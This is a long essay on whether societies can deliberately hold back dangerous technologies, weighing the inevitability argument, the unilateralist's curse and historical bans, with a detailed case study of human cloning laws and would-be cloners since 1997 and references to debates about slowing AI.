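# Can societies hold back a dangerous technology? The case for and against collective restraint

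## What the argument says and what it must show

Collective restraint occurs when several laboratories, companies or states all decide not to develop or use a technology that they could. A treaty, a law or an unwritten norm may hold them to that decision. Supporters argue that a society able to build something dangerous can also decide not to build it, and they point to technologies that people could have developed but did not, above all human cloning. Critics answer that such decisions do not last, or that they restrain only scrupulous actors.

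Two statements from 1998 express the critics' view plainly. Andy Grove of the chip maker Intel said, "Whatever can be done, will be done." He added that if established companies did not do it, newcomers would, and that if regulation blocked it, a new industry would grow up outside the rules. Grove spoke with some authority. Corcoran (1998), in *Intel CEO Andy Grove Steps Aside; A Founding Father Of Silicon Valley*, credited him with making most of the microprocessors on which the computer industry ran. Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist with no university post, had less authority. In January he had announced that he would open a clinic to clone babies for infertile couples, and in March he wrote in the magazine *Wired* that cloning was inevitable: "If I don't do it, someone else will." Dave Karpf set the two statements side by side in a 2024 essay on *Wired*'s back issues because the prediction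 about cloning had failed. Nobody has yet produced credible evidence that a cloned child has been born.

One failed prediction does not prove that restraint works. Seed may have been wrong because governments and universities stood in the way, because cloning a person was harder than he thought, or because hardly anyone wanted a clone. To tell these explanations apart, we have to examine each part of the argument for restraint separately.

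### Three premises

"Could but shouldn't" is a label for a family of arguments, and the members of the family differ in tone and in target. They share three premises:

1. Somebody could build the technology.
2. Nobody should build it, all things considered.
3. Persuasion, law or agreement can bring enough actors to hold back for long enough.

The first requirement is that someone could build the technology. If nobody can, leaving it unbuilt takes no decision, so the case is no evidence about restraint. In January 1998, experts disagreed about whether Seed could clone a human. Yury Verlinsky, who directed a reproductive genetics institute in Chicago, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Announces Plans for the First Human Clone* that he did not doubt Seed could be the first to do it, but did not expect that he would. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave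 Seed the same chance "as my Uncle Morty" in Time's *Cloning's Kevorkian*.

A technology can be possible in principle even if the one person who says he will build it is unable to. Seed needed more than know-how. In *Excerpts from Palca's Report*, the transcript of the radio story that made Seed known, Joe Palca reported that he had no money, no firm commitment from the doctors he needed and no couple willing to go through with it. Seed, however, told the Los Angeles Times that he had already picked four couples out of six.

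A harder problem in learning from past cases is that some technologies may have been held back only because few people wanted them. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a survey of attempts to control technology, says restrictions on human cloning succeeded because very few people wanted it. If he is right, cloning was not much of a test of restraint. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, would still count such cases. Her list of technologies that the world has not pursued starts with machines of no use to anybody, and she argues that an artificial intelligence likely to destroy its makers belongs with them, because people who understood what it would do would have no reason to build it. She grants that builders may misjudge the danger or benefit long before the harm occurs, and for those situations she cites valuable technologies that people slowed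 anyway, including nuclear energy and genetically modified food. Those cases are better evidence, because low demand for one technology tells us little about whether societies can restrain another that many people want and whose danger they dispute.

The second premise is a judgement on balance, and the reasons for it determine what kind of restraint would make sense. Time reported that President Clinton called Seed's plan "untested and unsafe and morally unacceptable". Further research could resolve the first two objections. Lori Andrews, a professor of law and bioethics, worried about the mutations and early deaths that researchers had seen in sheep, but better technique might one day remove that worry. MIT Technology Review's *Cloning Can't Be Stopped* argued that if cloning became medically safe, people would get used to it as they had got used to surrogate motherhood. But people who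 share Clinton's third objection, and think cloning a person is wrong in itself, will not change their minds just because the procedure has become reliable.

"All things considered" also includes the drawbacks of holding back. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the case for an idealised restraint on AI quite strong. He is much less sure of the versions that governments might actually adopt, since many would concentrate power in a few hands and some could cede ground to authoritarian states. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, an AI company, but the essay gives his own views.) A reader can agree that a wiser world would go slower and still reject every proposed treaty, so the premise has to be true of the restraint actually on offer.

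That leaves the third premise, where most of the dispute lies. It leaves open how many actors must hold back, for how many years, and how they come to do so. Grace thinks the task is often easier than it looks to the many people who picture a world government, or at least a treaty signed by every state. People all over the world refrain from eating sand because almost nobody would gain by it, and they refrain from wearing Victorian dress in the street, which some of them would enjoy, because it would look odd. Her examples show that restraint can arise without negotiation, though neither eating sand nor wearing Victorian dress gives anyone an advantage over a rival.

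### From relinquishment to slowing AI

Attempts to restrain an invention by general agreement predate the present debate. Sandberg mentions early efforts to limit the destructive power of aviation through global accords. The modern argument usually starts from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared what small groups might do with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and he did not believe that anyone could build a shield against these technologies. Drawing on the history of nuclear and biological arms control, he proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant giving up the lines of development that are too dangerous to pursue.

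In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom carefully formulated the opposing view as the technological completion conjecture, which holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability unless technological effort effectively ceases. Sandberg takes the conjecture seriously and sees it as a reason for coordinated effort to stop it from coming true.

By 2022 the argument had turned to AI and to historical cases. In an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas collected examples of technologies that states had delayed, abandoned or never built, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He argued that people underrate how often restraint happens because unbuilt technologies leave little trace, but he did not conclude that restraint would be easy for AI.

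In an essay published that December, Grace complained of a double standard. In the circles she knew, people who feared that AI might kill everyone had spent some fifteen years on the enormous task of designing a safe superhuman machine, yet they dismissed slowing the dangerous kind as too ambitious because it would mean coordinating many people. She concluded only that the first guess about whether to try slowing some AI research should be "probably", and that the idea deserved real thought before anyone dismissed it. Nate Sharpe has since gone further in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* He wants a pause in work on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do), with the money going to narrower tools and defences instead. While checking his draft, he found several older posts that made much the same argument.

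Grove's side also has more recent supporters. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes humanity's passage to very powerful AI as turbulent and "inevitable". He runs Anthropic, which builds such systems.

### Delays, moratoria and bans

Writers who agree on the need for restraint may still want different things, starting with how long it should last. A delay means only that a technology arrives later than it otherwise would. It needs no prohibition, and Grace counts a general fall in funding as one way to slow AI, along with a drift of researchers towards less risky projects. A moratorium is a halt meant to be lifted, either on a fixed date or once certain conditions hold. *Chicago Scientist Prepares to Clone Babies* (1998) reported that in January 1998 the White House was considering a new push for a fixed-date moratorium, a federal law that would stop human cloning for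 five years while people studied the legal and ethical questions. Grace's third way of slowing AI is a conditional moratorium, in which researchers would halt a class of systems until they had strong confidence in its safety. She adds that if the danger turned out to be intrinsic, the halt would never end. It would then amount to relinquishing the technology, which is the declared aim of a permanent ban from the start.

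Restraint can also apply at different stages. A ban on research would stop scientists from finding out how to make a cloned human embryo. A ban on development would stop them from turning that finding into a reliable procedure. A ban on use would allow both but forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with such an embryo. Sandberg concludes from his survey that research and commerce are easier to stop with bans than the technologies themselves. Scientists mostly work in the open and depend on grants and reputation, and companies avoid lawsuits, whereas a criminal has already accepted the risk of breaking the law. Governments can also restrain technology indirectly. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1952, the United States can order inventors to keep a patent secret, which has reduced later inventions that would have built on the secret ones.

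Restraint also depends on who takes part, and a government's measures can fall far short of covering everyone. In 1997, Clinton barred the use of federal money for human cloning experiments but asked privately funded enterprises to hold back voluntarily, according to the Los Angeles Times. The ban therefore did not cover Seed, who was raising private funds.

For AI, Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by a single actor from collective restraint. A company with a head start can use it for safety work, which he calls burning a lead, or it can drop out of the race. It can do either without anyone else's agreement. But a six-month lead gives it at most six months for that work, and if it drops out, the other companies go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid. These limits are the reason to seek collective restraint. Carlsmith thinks such restraint is more likely to come from rules that bind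 all the companies within one country, where a state already exists to enforce them, than from rules between countries, though he is fairly pessimistic even about domestic rules.

### What would count as success

Suppose that some form of restraint delays a technology by ten years. Whether it has succeeded depends on what the ten years were for.

Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in two years, and a safeguard against it needs eight years of work. A ten-year delay moves the technology's arrival to year twelve, four years after the safeguard is ready, but a five-year delay moves it only to year seven, one year too soon. Carlsmith holds that even limited or temporary restraint can make a large difference in this way, because safety work takes time, whoever does it. But the delay helps only if researchers can make progress on the safeguard before the technology exists. One objection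 that Grace collects is that they mostly cannot, and that the best safety work comes just before the dangerous system does. If so, a ten-year delay early on would help little, and a short halt just before the technology arrives would help more.

Sandberg illustrates the value of timing with an imagined history. There was no strong reason for long sea voyages to come before vaccines, and if vaccines had come first, the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that ships brought. Both technologies arrive in either order, so restraint could be very valuable even if the completion conjecture is true.

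For other purposes, the same ten-year delay is a failure. If someone believes that nobody should ever clone a human being, the delay only postpones the wrong. If someone believes that a technology will kill everyone whenever it arrives, whatever the safeguards, the delay gives everyone ten more years of life before the catastrophe. Grace warns against dismissing those years. She suspects that people who think about AI risk have a bad habit of treating a temporary halt as no halt at all.

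The argument must be as careful about a ban's coverage as about its duration, because Sandberg found no ban that was watertight. One of his examples is a 2006 American law that stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Determined gamblers could get round it, but it prevented the growth of an online gambling industry aimed at the United States. That is a substantial result when the harm grows with the number of people involved. But if a single builder could harm everybody, a ban may fail even if only one in a hundred evades it.

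### Five objections

Critics seldom deny that somebody could build the technology. Four of their objections target the third premise and one targets the second. The objection from inevitability, which is Grove's, is that somebody will sooner or later do whatever people can do. The objection from displacement is that a ban moves the work to places it does not cover. Seed, for example, told *The Boston Globe* that he would take his project to Mexico if the United States blocked it. The racing objection is that rivals who all fear the outcome will press on anyway because each would rather get there first. The objection from cheating is that some parties will sign an agreement and carry on in secret where the others cannot check. The objection from lost benefits is that restraint, even where it works, may sacrifice cures, wealth or protection against other dangers worth more than the harm it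 prevents.

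## The claim that whatever can be built will be built

Andy Grove predicted, without conditions or a date, that whatever can be done will be done. Nick Bostrom made a more careful claim of the same kind, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He wrote that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

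In the conjecture, a capability is something people become able to do, such as crossing an ocean by air. Several different machines might provide it, so abandoning one design does not refute the conjecture. "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Bostrom allows that people might obtain a capability and never use it, so a ban on starting pregnancies with cloned embryos could last forever even if the conjecture is true.

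Looser versions of the claim are easier to refute. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, extends it to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. Taken literally, that is almost certainly false. Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while civilisation has finite time and materials, so there must be some fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He rightly finds this objection uninteresting, since the important question is whether an advanced civilisation can get a significant capability once somebody wants it.

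Bostrom also says "eventually" without giving a timescale, so a technology that arrives five centuries late fits his conjecture as well as one that arrives next year. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. The pourer decides where the piles rise first, but if the pouring continues, sand fills the whole box. Similarly, funding can change the order in which capabilities arrive without changing the final list. Sandberg's own examples include long delays. Charles Babbage designed one of his mechanical calculators, Difference Engine No. 2, in the late 1840s, and engineers finished building most of it only in 1991, although the workshops of his day could probably have made the parts precisely enough. Nobody held the machine back on purpose, but people trying to delay a dangerous technology would welcome a delay of 140 years.

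Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be so difficult that no amount of effort would ever reach it. Or people might be able to develop a capability but never do so, even though research in general continued. Permanent relinquishment would have to be a case of the second kind, so its supporters have to reject the conjecture, while supporters of a ten-year moratorium can consistently accept it.

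### Why the claim is plausible

The best support for inevitability comes from inventions that several people reach at once. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to trigger the split, and realised that a chain reaction could cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell nobody, but he assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that he was correct. When several laboratories are one step from a discovery, one physicist's silence delays it very little. Sandberg agrees that inventions sometimes arrive this way, once the groundwork exists and many people are interested. He adds that other ideas, such as the semaphore telegraph, go undeveloped for a long time before anyone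 puts in the money or effort.

Bostrom's "eventually" rests on technologies becoming easier to develop over time. Better instruments and better understanding, developed for other purposes, can make a neglected route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. The hydrogen bomb partly fits this pattern, because its mechanism became easier to work out while the bomb itself remained hard to build. Until the late 1970s, outsiders believed that only four governments knew the mechanism, and all four had kept it secret. Then the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced it together and published it. Sandberg observes that although governments failed to keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret, they could still restrict the materials and key components.

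The remaining support is the sheer number of people who might go ahead. Suppose that each of N actors decides independently and proceeds with probability p. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one proceeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 5 actors each have an independent 5% chance of building a technology, the chance that at least one of them builds it is 23%. With 20 actors it is 64%, and with 100 it is above 99%, even though each actor would very probably refrain.

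The same formula can also measure what partial restraint achieves. If laws and norms cut each actor's probability of proceeding from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one of 20 actors proceeds falls from 64% to 18%. If all 20 decide again each year, the average wait before someone proceeds rises from about 1.6 years to about 5.5. Someone eventually proceeds in both cases, but the extra four years or so may be worth having.

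Whether a technology will eventually be built depends on how the chance of building it changes from year to year. If the yearly chance stays above some fixed level, the technology will arrive with probability one. If it shrinks fast enough, the technology may never arrive. A yearly chance that starts at 10% and halves every year gives only about a 19% chance that the technology is ever built. Bostrom makes the same mathematical point about civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover, which eventually break out of the cycle unless their chance of doing so falls towards zero quickly enough. The dispute over inevitability is therefore partly about whether the yearly chance will rise or fall. Falling costs raise it. A strengthening taboo would lower it, and so would a substitute that removes the demand, as petroleum did for whale oil.

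### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and his co-authors showed that honest error, without greed or recklessness, is enough to make one actor proceed when others hold back. They imagine a group in which everyone cares only about the common good and anyone can act alone. If an action is harmful, the person most likely to take it is whoever has most overestimated its value. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably paid too much. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction thought the item was worth less.

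In the model, an initiative has a true value V, which is negative if the initiative is harmful. Each actor sees V plus an independent random error and proceeds if the total is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one actor wrongly approves a harmful initiative with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N actors does so with probability 1 − F(−V)^N. If V = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a typical error is as big as the harm, and a lone actor wrongly proceeds 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor proceeds is almost exactly one half with four actors and 97% with 20. Because the actors are unbiased, the average estimate of a large group would be close to the true value, but the decision depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the true value as the group grows.

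In 1859 many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, released a few because he thought they could do little harm and would provide some hunting. They multiplied and became the country's most reviled pest.

An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) proved that P, the probability that someone builds the technology, approaches 1 as the number of actors N grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it. This exception matters for very dangerous technologies, because no one would then make a big enough mistake to build them. Katja Grace hopes that this is true of machines likely to destroy their makers, since even the most optimistic builder will see the danger if it is plain enough. The hope fails where experts disagree widely, because somebody's error can then be large.

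"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that each actor become less willing to act alone. Actors can pool their evidence, defer to a law or a majority vote, or allow for the likelihood that they are mistaken if they alone want to proceed. In one worked case, initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, and errors are as large as the usual spread of values. A lone actor should then proceed only if the estimated value is above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four.

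This advice would have stopped some people whom many now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American documents on the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he should not. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises Bostrom and colleagues' admission that the principle might not have done well if people had always followed it. They reply that we may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that past societies had a strong bias towards obedience which the curse happened to offset. They suspect that this bias is weaker in modern science, which honours those who are first. All that seems fair, but it leaves the principle as a rule for particular situations, most persuasive where one person's mistake would be large and irreversible.

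The same arithmetic can also prevent restraint. If a treaty takes effect only when all 20 states have ratified it, and each does so independently with probability 95%, it takes effect 36% of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors treat this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. This is a reason to be wary of collective restraint that any single government can block.

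### When choices move together, or one builder is not enough

Real actors are seldom independent. They read the same papers, answer to the same public and react to the same events. Rotblat kept silent until war broke out in Europe, then decided the risk of a German bomb justified telling his colleagues. The war must have changed many other minds at the same time. The 2013 draft acknowledges that real actors are unlikely to have independent information.

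Many technologies also require more than one willing party. Richard Seed could not clone anybody without doctors, money and a willing couple. To see how much these two complications matter, suppose there are 20 actors, each with a 5% chance of being willing, and a project goes ahead when a certain number of them are willing. In the middle column below, there is a 50% chance that all 20 share a single judgement and a 50% chance that each decides independently.

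| Willing actors required | All decide independently | Shared judgement half the time | Always one shared judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 35% | 5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 6.3% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 5% |

If people decide independently, needing five participants instead of one cuts the risk from 64% to well under 1%. People who say "someone will do it anyway" overlook this difference because they assume that one participant is enough.

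Correlated judgement has opposite effects at the top and bottom of the table. It makes everybody safer when one actor can build the technology alone, because a lone optimist becomes rarer, but less safe when the project takes five, because all five are more likely to make the same mistake. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a general result of this kind for committees, showing that correlation erodes the protection each voting rule would otherwise give, whether approval takes one vote, a majority or every vote. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a simulated panel of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time, would all be wrong together once in twenty million cases if their errors were independent. They were all wrong about once in 2,000 cases with a moderate correlation of 0.2,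 and about once in 66 with a correlation of 0.5.

A large team is therefore a good safeguard against an eccentric, but it offers little protection against a mistake that a whole profession or a frightened government shares.

### What history says about inevitability

Historians and sociologists of technology have mostly given up the idea that machines develop by a logic of their own. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) contrasts their view, that societies shape technologies, with the way American public figures speak of AI as an outside force acting on people. It also gives an example of how a belief about what others will do can produce the feared result. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt warned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the letter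 led in time to the American bomb project. Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb, but the expectation that it would do so helped get one built in the United States.

The more specific reply is path dependence, in which early choices attract money, skills and equipment that make the chosen route cheaper and its rivals harder to start. Matthijs Maas gives an example from computing in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Early attention and funding went to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, and this may have set back neural networks, which learn from examples, by decades. Sandberg notes that the completion conjecture amounts to denying that such effects last, and that most studies of path dependence cover fairly short stretches of history. These studies are good evidence against the claim that whatever can be built will be built soon, but weak evidence against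 the claim that it will be built eventually.

Whether a technology gets built also depends on who will pay for it. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to applied uses such as modelling nuclear explosions. Work on thinking machines lost a major source of funding for a while, though the decision did not end their development.

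The DARPA programme is on Maas's long list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He calls them candidate cases, which is the right term because they differ a great deal. Investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Most nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered ended without a weapon.

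Maas thinks that even this list is too short. People remember new weapons and broken treaties, while a proposal that went nowhere ends up in a footnote or goes unrecorded. Some decisions remain secret, and some technologies are so completely absent that nobody now suspects they were ever considered. When historians do find a state that rejected a weapon, they may assume that the weapon would never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. All of this would make restraint look rarer than it was.

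It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count an impractical technology as a restrained one. Electric cars are the most doubtful example on the list. They had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to culture, since buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and dreamed of touring in them. A simpler explanation is that the batteries of the day could not match a petrol engine, and only modern lithium-ion batteries narrowed the gap. The two explanations are hard to separate, because electric cars seemed feminine partly due to their short range and because they did not need to be cranked by hand. Either way, buyers who chose petrol cars were not rejecting electric ones out of fear.

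Maas grants much of this. In some cases, he says, people apparently cancelled a project because they thought it unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and in others the cause was infighting or political instability. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few. Only these few bear on whether societies can hold back on purpose. To count a case as deliberate restraint, we would want evidence from the time showing that the decision-makers expected the technology to work, that somebody wanted it, and that its danger or wrongness helped to stop them.

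A list of unbuilt things also cannot show how often restraint succeeds without a matching count of dangerous technologies that people considered and did build. The list cannot refute Bostrom's conjecture either, since anything still unbuilt may yet be built, as the sawmills eventually were. It does refute Grove's slogan, if we take that to mean that people promptly build whatever they can.

### When bans might work

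The more useful question, then, is which technologies people can hold back for long enough to matter. Sandberg looked through past bans, on everything from margarine to military weather modification, for patterns. He concluded that a ban can work under three conditions:

- The technology takes large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious.
- Few people want it, or nobody does.
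- There is a single point of decision and enforcement.

Each condition affects the chance that at least one of many actors will proceed. Expensive infrastructure reduces N, the number who could proceed, and visible infrastructure makes it easier to catch those who try. Weak demand reduces p, the chance that any one of them will proceed. A single decision-maker replaces many separate choices with one, though that choice can still be wrong. National law provides a single decision-maker only within a country. Bostrom and his co-authors warn that if every actor defers to national law, the same problem recurs between nations, because the country that values the project most is the most likely to allow it.

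Sandberg argues that bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to watch, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties have a stake. Recreational drugs fit that description, and they remain in widespread use despite decades of effort to suppress them. The American government also largely failed when it tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls in the 1990s, because code is easy to copy and send, and the internet was growing.

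The Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, is that a technology is easiest to control early, when people know least about its effects. By the time they understand the harm, it has customers and investors, and people have built habits around it. A ban early enough to cause little disruption will therefore often rest on a guess about the harm. Sandberg describes a political form of the dilemma, in which the people who will have a stake in a technology rarely know of it when they could influence it most.

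Sandberg drew his conditions from the examples he uses to illustrate them, so they are hypotheses until other cases support them. The informative cases are those where only some of the conditions hold, such as a technology that few people want but a small clinic could use, or one that requires enormous plants but that several governments badly want. If a ban on something cheap and popular that many groups could build held for decades, it would count against all three conditions.

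## Human cloning since 1997

Human cloning clearly meets only one of Sandberg's conditions for a workable ban. Few people seem to want it, but a project would not need a huge facility, and no single authority decides for every country. A small clinic with the right skills might manage it in secret. Cloning is therefore a fair test of whether weak demand is enough to make restraint last, provided that someone could have cloned a person.

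### How cloning works

The method is somatic cell nuclear transfer, which produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. A somatic cell is any cell of the body other than a sperm or an egg. The procedure, which Steinbock (2006), in *Reproductive Cloning*, sets out in some detail, runs as follows:

1. A technician removes the nucleus, which holds almost all the DNA, from an egg.
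2. The technician puts in the nucleus of a somatic cell from the individual to be copied, usually by fusing the cell with the emptied egg in a jolt of electricity.
3. If this works, the egg starts to divide as though a sperm had fertilised it.
4. After five or six days in the laboratory it has become a blastocyst, an embryo of roughly 30 to 150 cells.

The next step depends on the purpose. In reproductive cloning, a doctor transfers the embryo to a woman's uterus in the hope of a birth. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it. Stem cells can grow into many kinds of tissue. These cells would carry a patient's own DNA, so researchers hoped the patient's immune system would accept them.

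A laboratory that clones embryos for research carries out every step needed to clone a baby except transferring the embryo to a uterus. Anyone who wants to ban cloned babies has to choose whether to forbid only the transfer or the creation of cloned embryos as well.

### Laws after Dolly

News of Dolly broke in February 1997, and on 4 March President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning. He also gave a national bioethics commission ninety days to advise him. Its members could not agree on whether cloning a child would be wrong in itself, so they based their case on safety, which all of them accepted as a reason to hold back. They recommended continuing the funding moratorium and returning to the moral questions after a five-year halt.

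Congress then tried to write a permanent law. Two rival bills came before the Senate in February 1998, and the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, described how each side blocked the other's bill. The Republican bill would have made it a crime to use nuclear transfer for human cloning. Biotechnology companies, patients' groups and academics opposed it because they feared it would hinder stem cell research, and it won only 42 of the 60 votes it needed. The Democratic bill would have banned only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a uterus. The National Right to Life Committee, which opposes abortion, objected that scientists could then create embryos as long as they destroyed them, and the bill died in committee. Although 89% of Americans in a poll after Dolly had called cloning humans morally unacceptable, and the biotechnology industry said it opposed cloning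 people, Congress passed no law because senators could not agree about research embryos.

By about the start of 2001, ten US states, including California and Michigan, had passed laws on human cloning. In the rest of the country, no statute prohibited a privately funded attempt to clone a human, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, said it had the power to stop one. Some lawyers and campaigners doubted that the FDA had this power.

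Other governments moved faster. In January 1998, days after Richard Seed's radio interview, nineteen European countries signed a Council of Europe protocol in Paris against making genetically identical human beings. The protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so signing alone did not outlaw the cloning of babies, although The Harvard Crimson reported that the countries had done so. Within a few years, more than thirty countries had their own bans.

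International agreement ran into the same difficulty as the Senate bills. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly called on states to "prohibit all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". The New Atlantis' *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015) quotes these words with approval. But the declaration is not binding, and a government that wanted research cloning could argue that cloning embryos for medicine was compatible with human dignity. Many countries have never banned even reproductive cloning, according to *Human reproductive cloning* (2020), an essay by the Stanford law professor Greely.

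### What became of the would-be cloners

If bans simply move work elsewhere, somebody should have used those gaps. Several people promised to.

Seed had threatened to move to Mexico if Congress banned human cloning. A news story that Choate (1998) reposted to a mailing list that September named Tijuana as the destination. Congress passed no ban, but near the end of the year Seed announced a move anyway, to Japan, whose laws did not prohibit the research. The Irish Times' *Plans to clone humans announced* reports that he claimed to have a site and part of the money for an animal cloning laboratory and a fertility clinic, and that he predicted a human clone within two years.

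The announcement shocked many people in Japan. Progress Educational Trust's *Japan to ban human cloning* links the government's bill to a public outcry over loopholes in the existing regulations. According to Nudeshima's *Human Cloning Legislation in Japan* (2001), the bill failed in the spring of 2000, and parliament passed a second version on 30 November. Anyone who transfers a cloned embryo to a uterus now faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to ten million yen, or both. The law is less strict about research cloning. Under Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Regulation of Human Cloning Techniques* (2000), a scientist who wants to make a cloned embryo must notify the minister, wait up to sixty days and follow official guidelines. The Japan Times' *Draw the line at human clones* (2000) noted that the penalties were much more severe than those first proposed and said the law would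 take effect the following June.

Seed thus had about thirty months between his announcement and the ban, longer than the two years he had said he needed, but nothing came of the project. When Time spoke to him a year after his first announcement, he would not name his partner or the three others he said were on his team, and he conceded that they were spending no more than ten hours a week on it. Greely concludes that Seed seems to have done nothing.

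Seed's announced move to Japan, the only such move to a permissive jurisdiction, produced no clone. It probably helped to make Japan less permissive, though Japan might well have legislated without him. That the law changed after his announcement matters because people who argue that restrictions displace research usually assume that the set of permissive countries is fixed.

Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, and Panayiotis Zavos, who runs an institute in the United States that treats male infertility, promised in the early 2000s to produce a clone within two years. Each later said he had started a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, but neither announced a birth. By 2006, Steinbock could not tell whether they were still trying, and her search for "reproductive cloning" on the website of Zavos's institute found nothing. Zavos was still talking about his efforts in 2008, but Greely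 writes that people had stopped listening by then. *The Father of Human Cloning Speaks Out* (Vaughn, 2026) includes an interview recorded in 2020 in which Zavos still defends cloning as a way for people without working reproductive organs to have a biological child.

Clonaid came closest to the pattern that critics of bans predict. The Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believe that humans descend from extraterrestrials, founded it in 1997, and the chemist Brigitte Boisselier led the work. Clonaid ran a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, until the FDA stopped it, and then moved to the Bahamas. It also claimed to have the volunteers and money that Seed lacked, saying that fifty women had volunteered to carry the embryos and that a wealthy couple who wanted to clone their dead daughter had promised funding.

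On 27 December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. It refused independent tests, supposedly to protect the families' privacy, though comparing a child's DNA with the donor's would have settled the matter cheaply. The Center for Public Integrity's *Favorable logistics* followed the company to Brazil, where Boisselier was offering clones at a special price of about $200,000, and found that the company had offered only a photograph as evidence. Enforcement in West Virginia therefore displaced a group of believers and their publicity, but nobody has shown that it displaced any cloning.

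### Was it possible?

All these promises date from a time when the world's best laboratories could not do what Seed and Clonaid said they were about to do. Researchers could take the nucleus out of a human or monkey egg and fuse another cell into it, but the egg then divided a few times and died. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported stem cells from cloned human embryos, but investigators found that he had fabricated the results. British scientists cloned a human embryo in 2005, but it was short-lived. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon, which used more than 15,000 monkey eggs over the years, obtained stem cells in 2007 but no baby monkeys.

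Mitalipov's group finally cloned human embryos that survived long enough to yield stem cells in 2013. Other laboratories soon repeated the work. In January 2018 a Chinese group reported the first births of monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. Success rates remain low:

| Attempt | What the researchers started with | Live births |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (born 1996) | 277 eggs, of which 29 became embryos | 1 |
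| Monkeys, Pittsburgh (2004) | 135 embryos in 25 females; no pregnancy lasted more than a month | 0 |
| Macaques, China (reported 2018) | about 80 embryos, which led to six pregnancies | 2 |
| Rhesus monkey, China (reported 2024) | 113 embryos | 1 |

The rows are not quite comparable, because the first counts eggs that never became embryos as failures and the others leave them out. Still, the macaque figures, two births from 80 embryos, roughly suggest a success rate of 2.5% per embryo. If human embryos did as well, and each succeeded or failed independently, a clinic that transferred ten would have a 22% chance of at least one birth, and it would need to transfer 28 for an even chance. That would require many eggs and several women willing to carry pregnancies that would mostly fail. It would be cruel and expensive, but a rich and determined client could attempt it.

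Nobody knows whether human embryos would do as well. According to Futurism's *Meat Space*, scientists have so far cloned primates only from fetal cells, whereas Dolly was cloned from an adult's cell. This difference matters because most people who have said they want a clone want a copy of someone already born.

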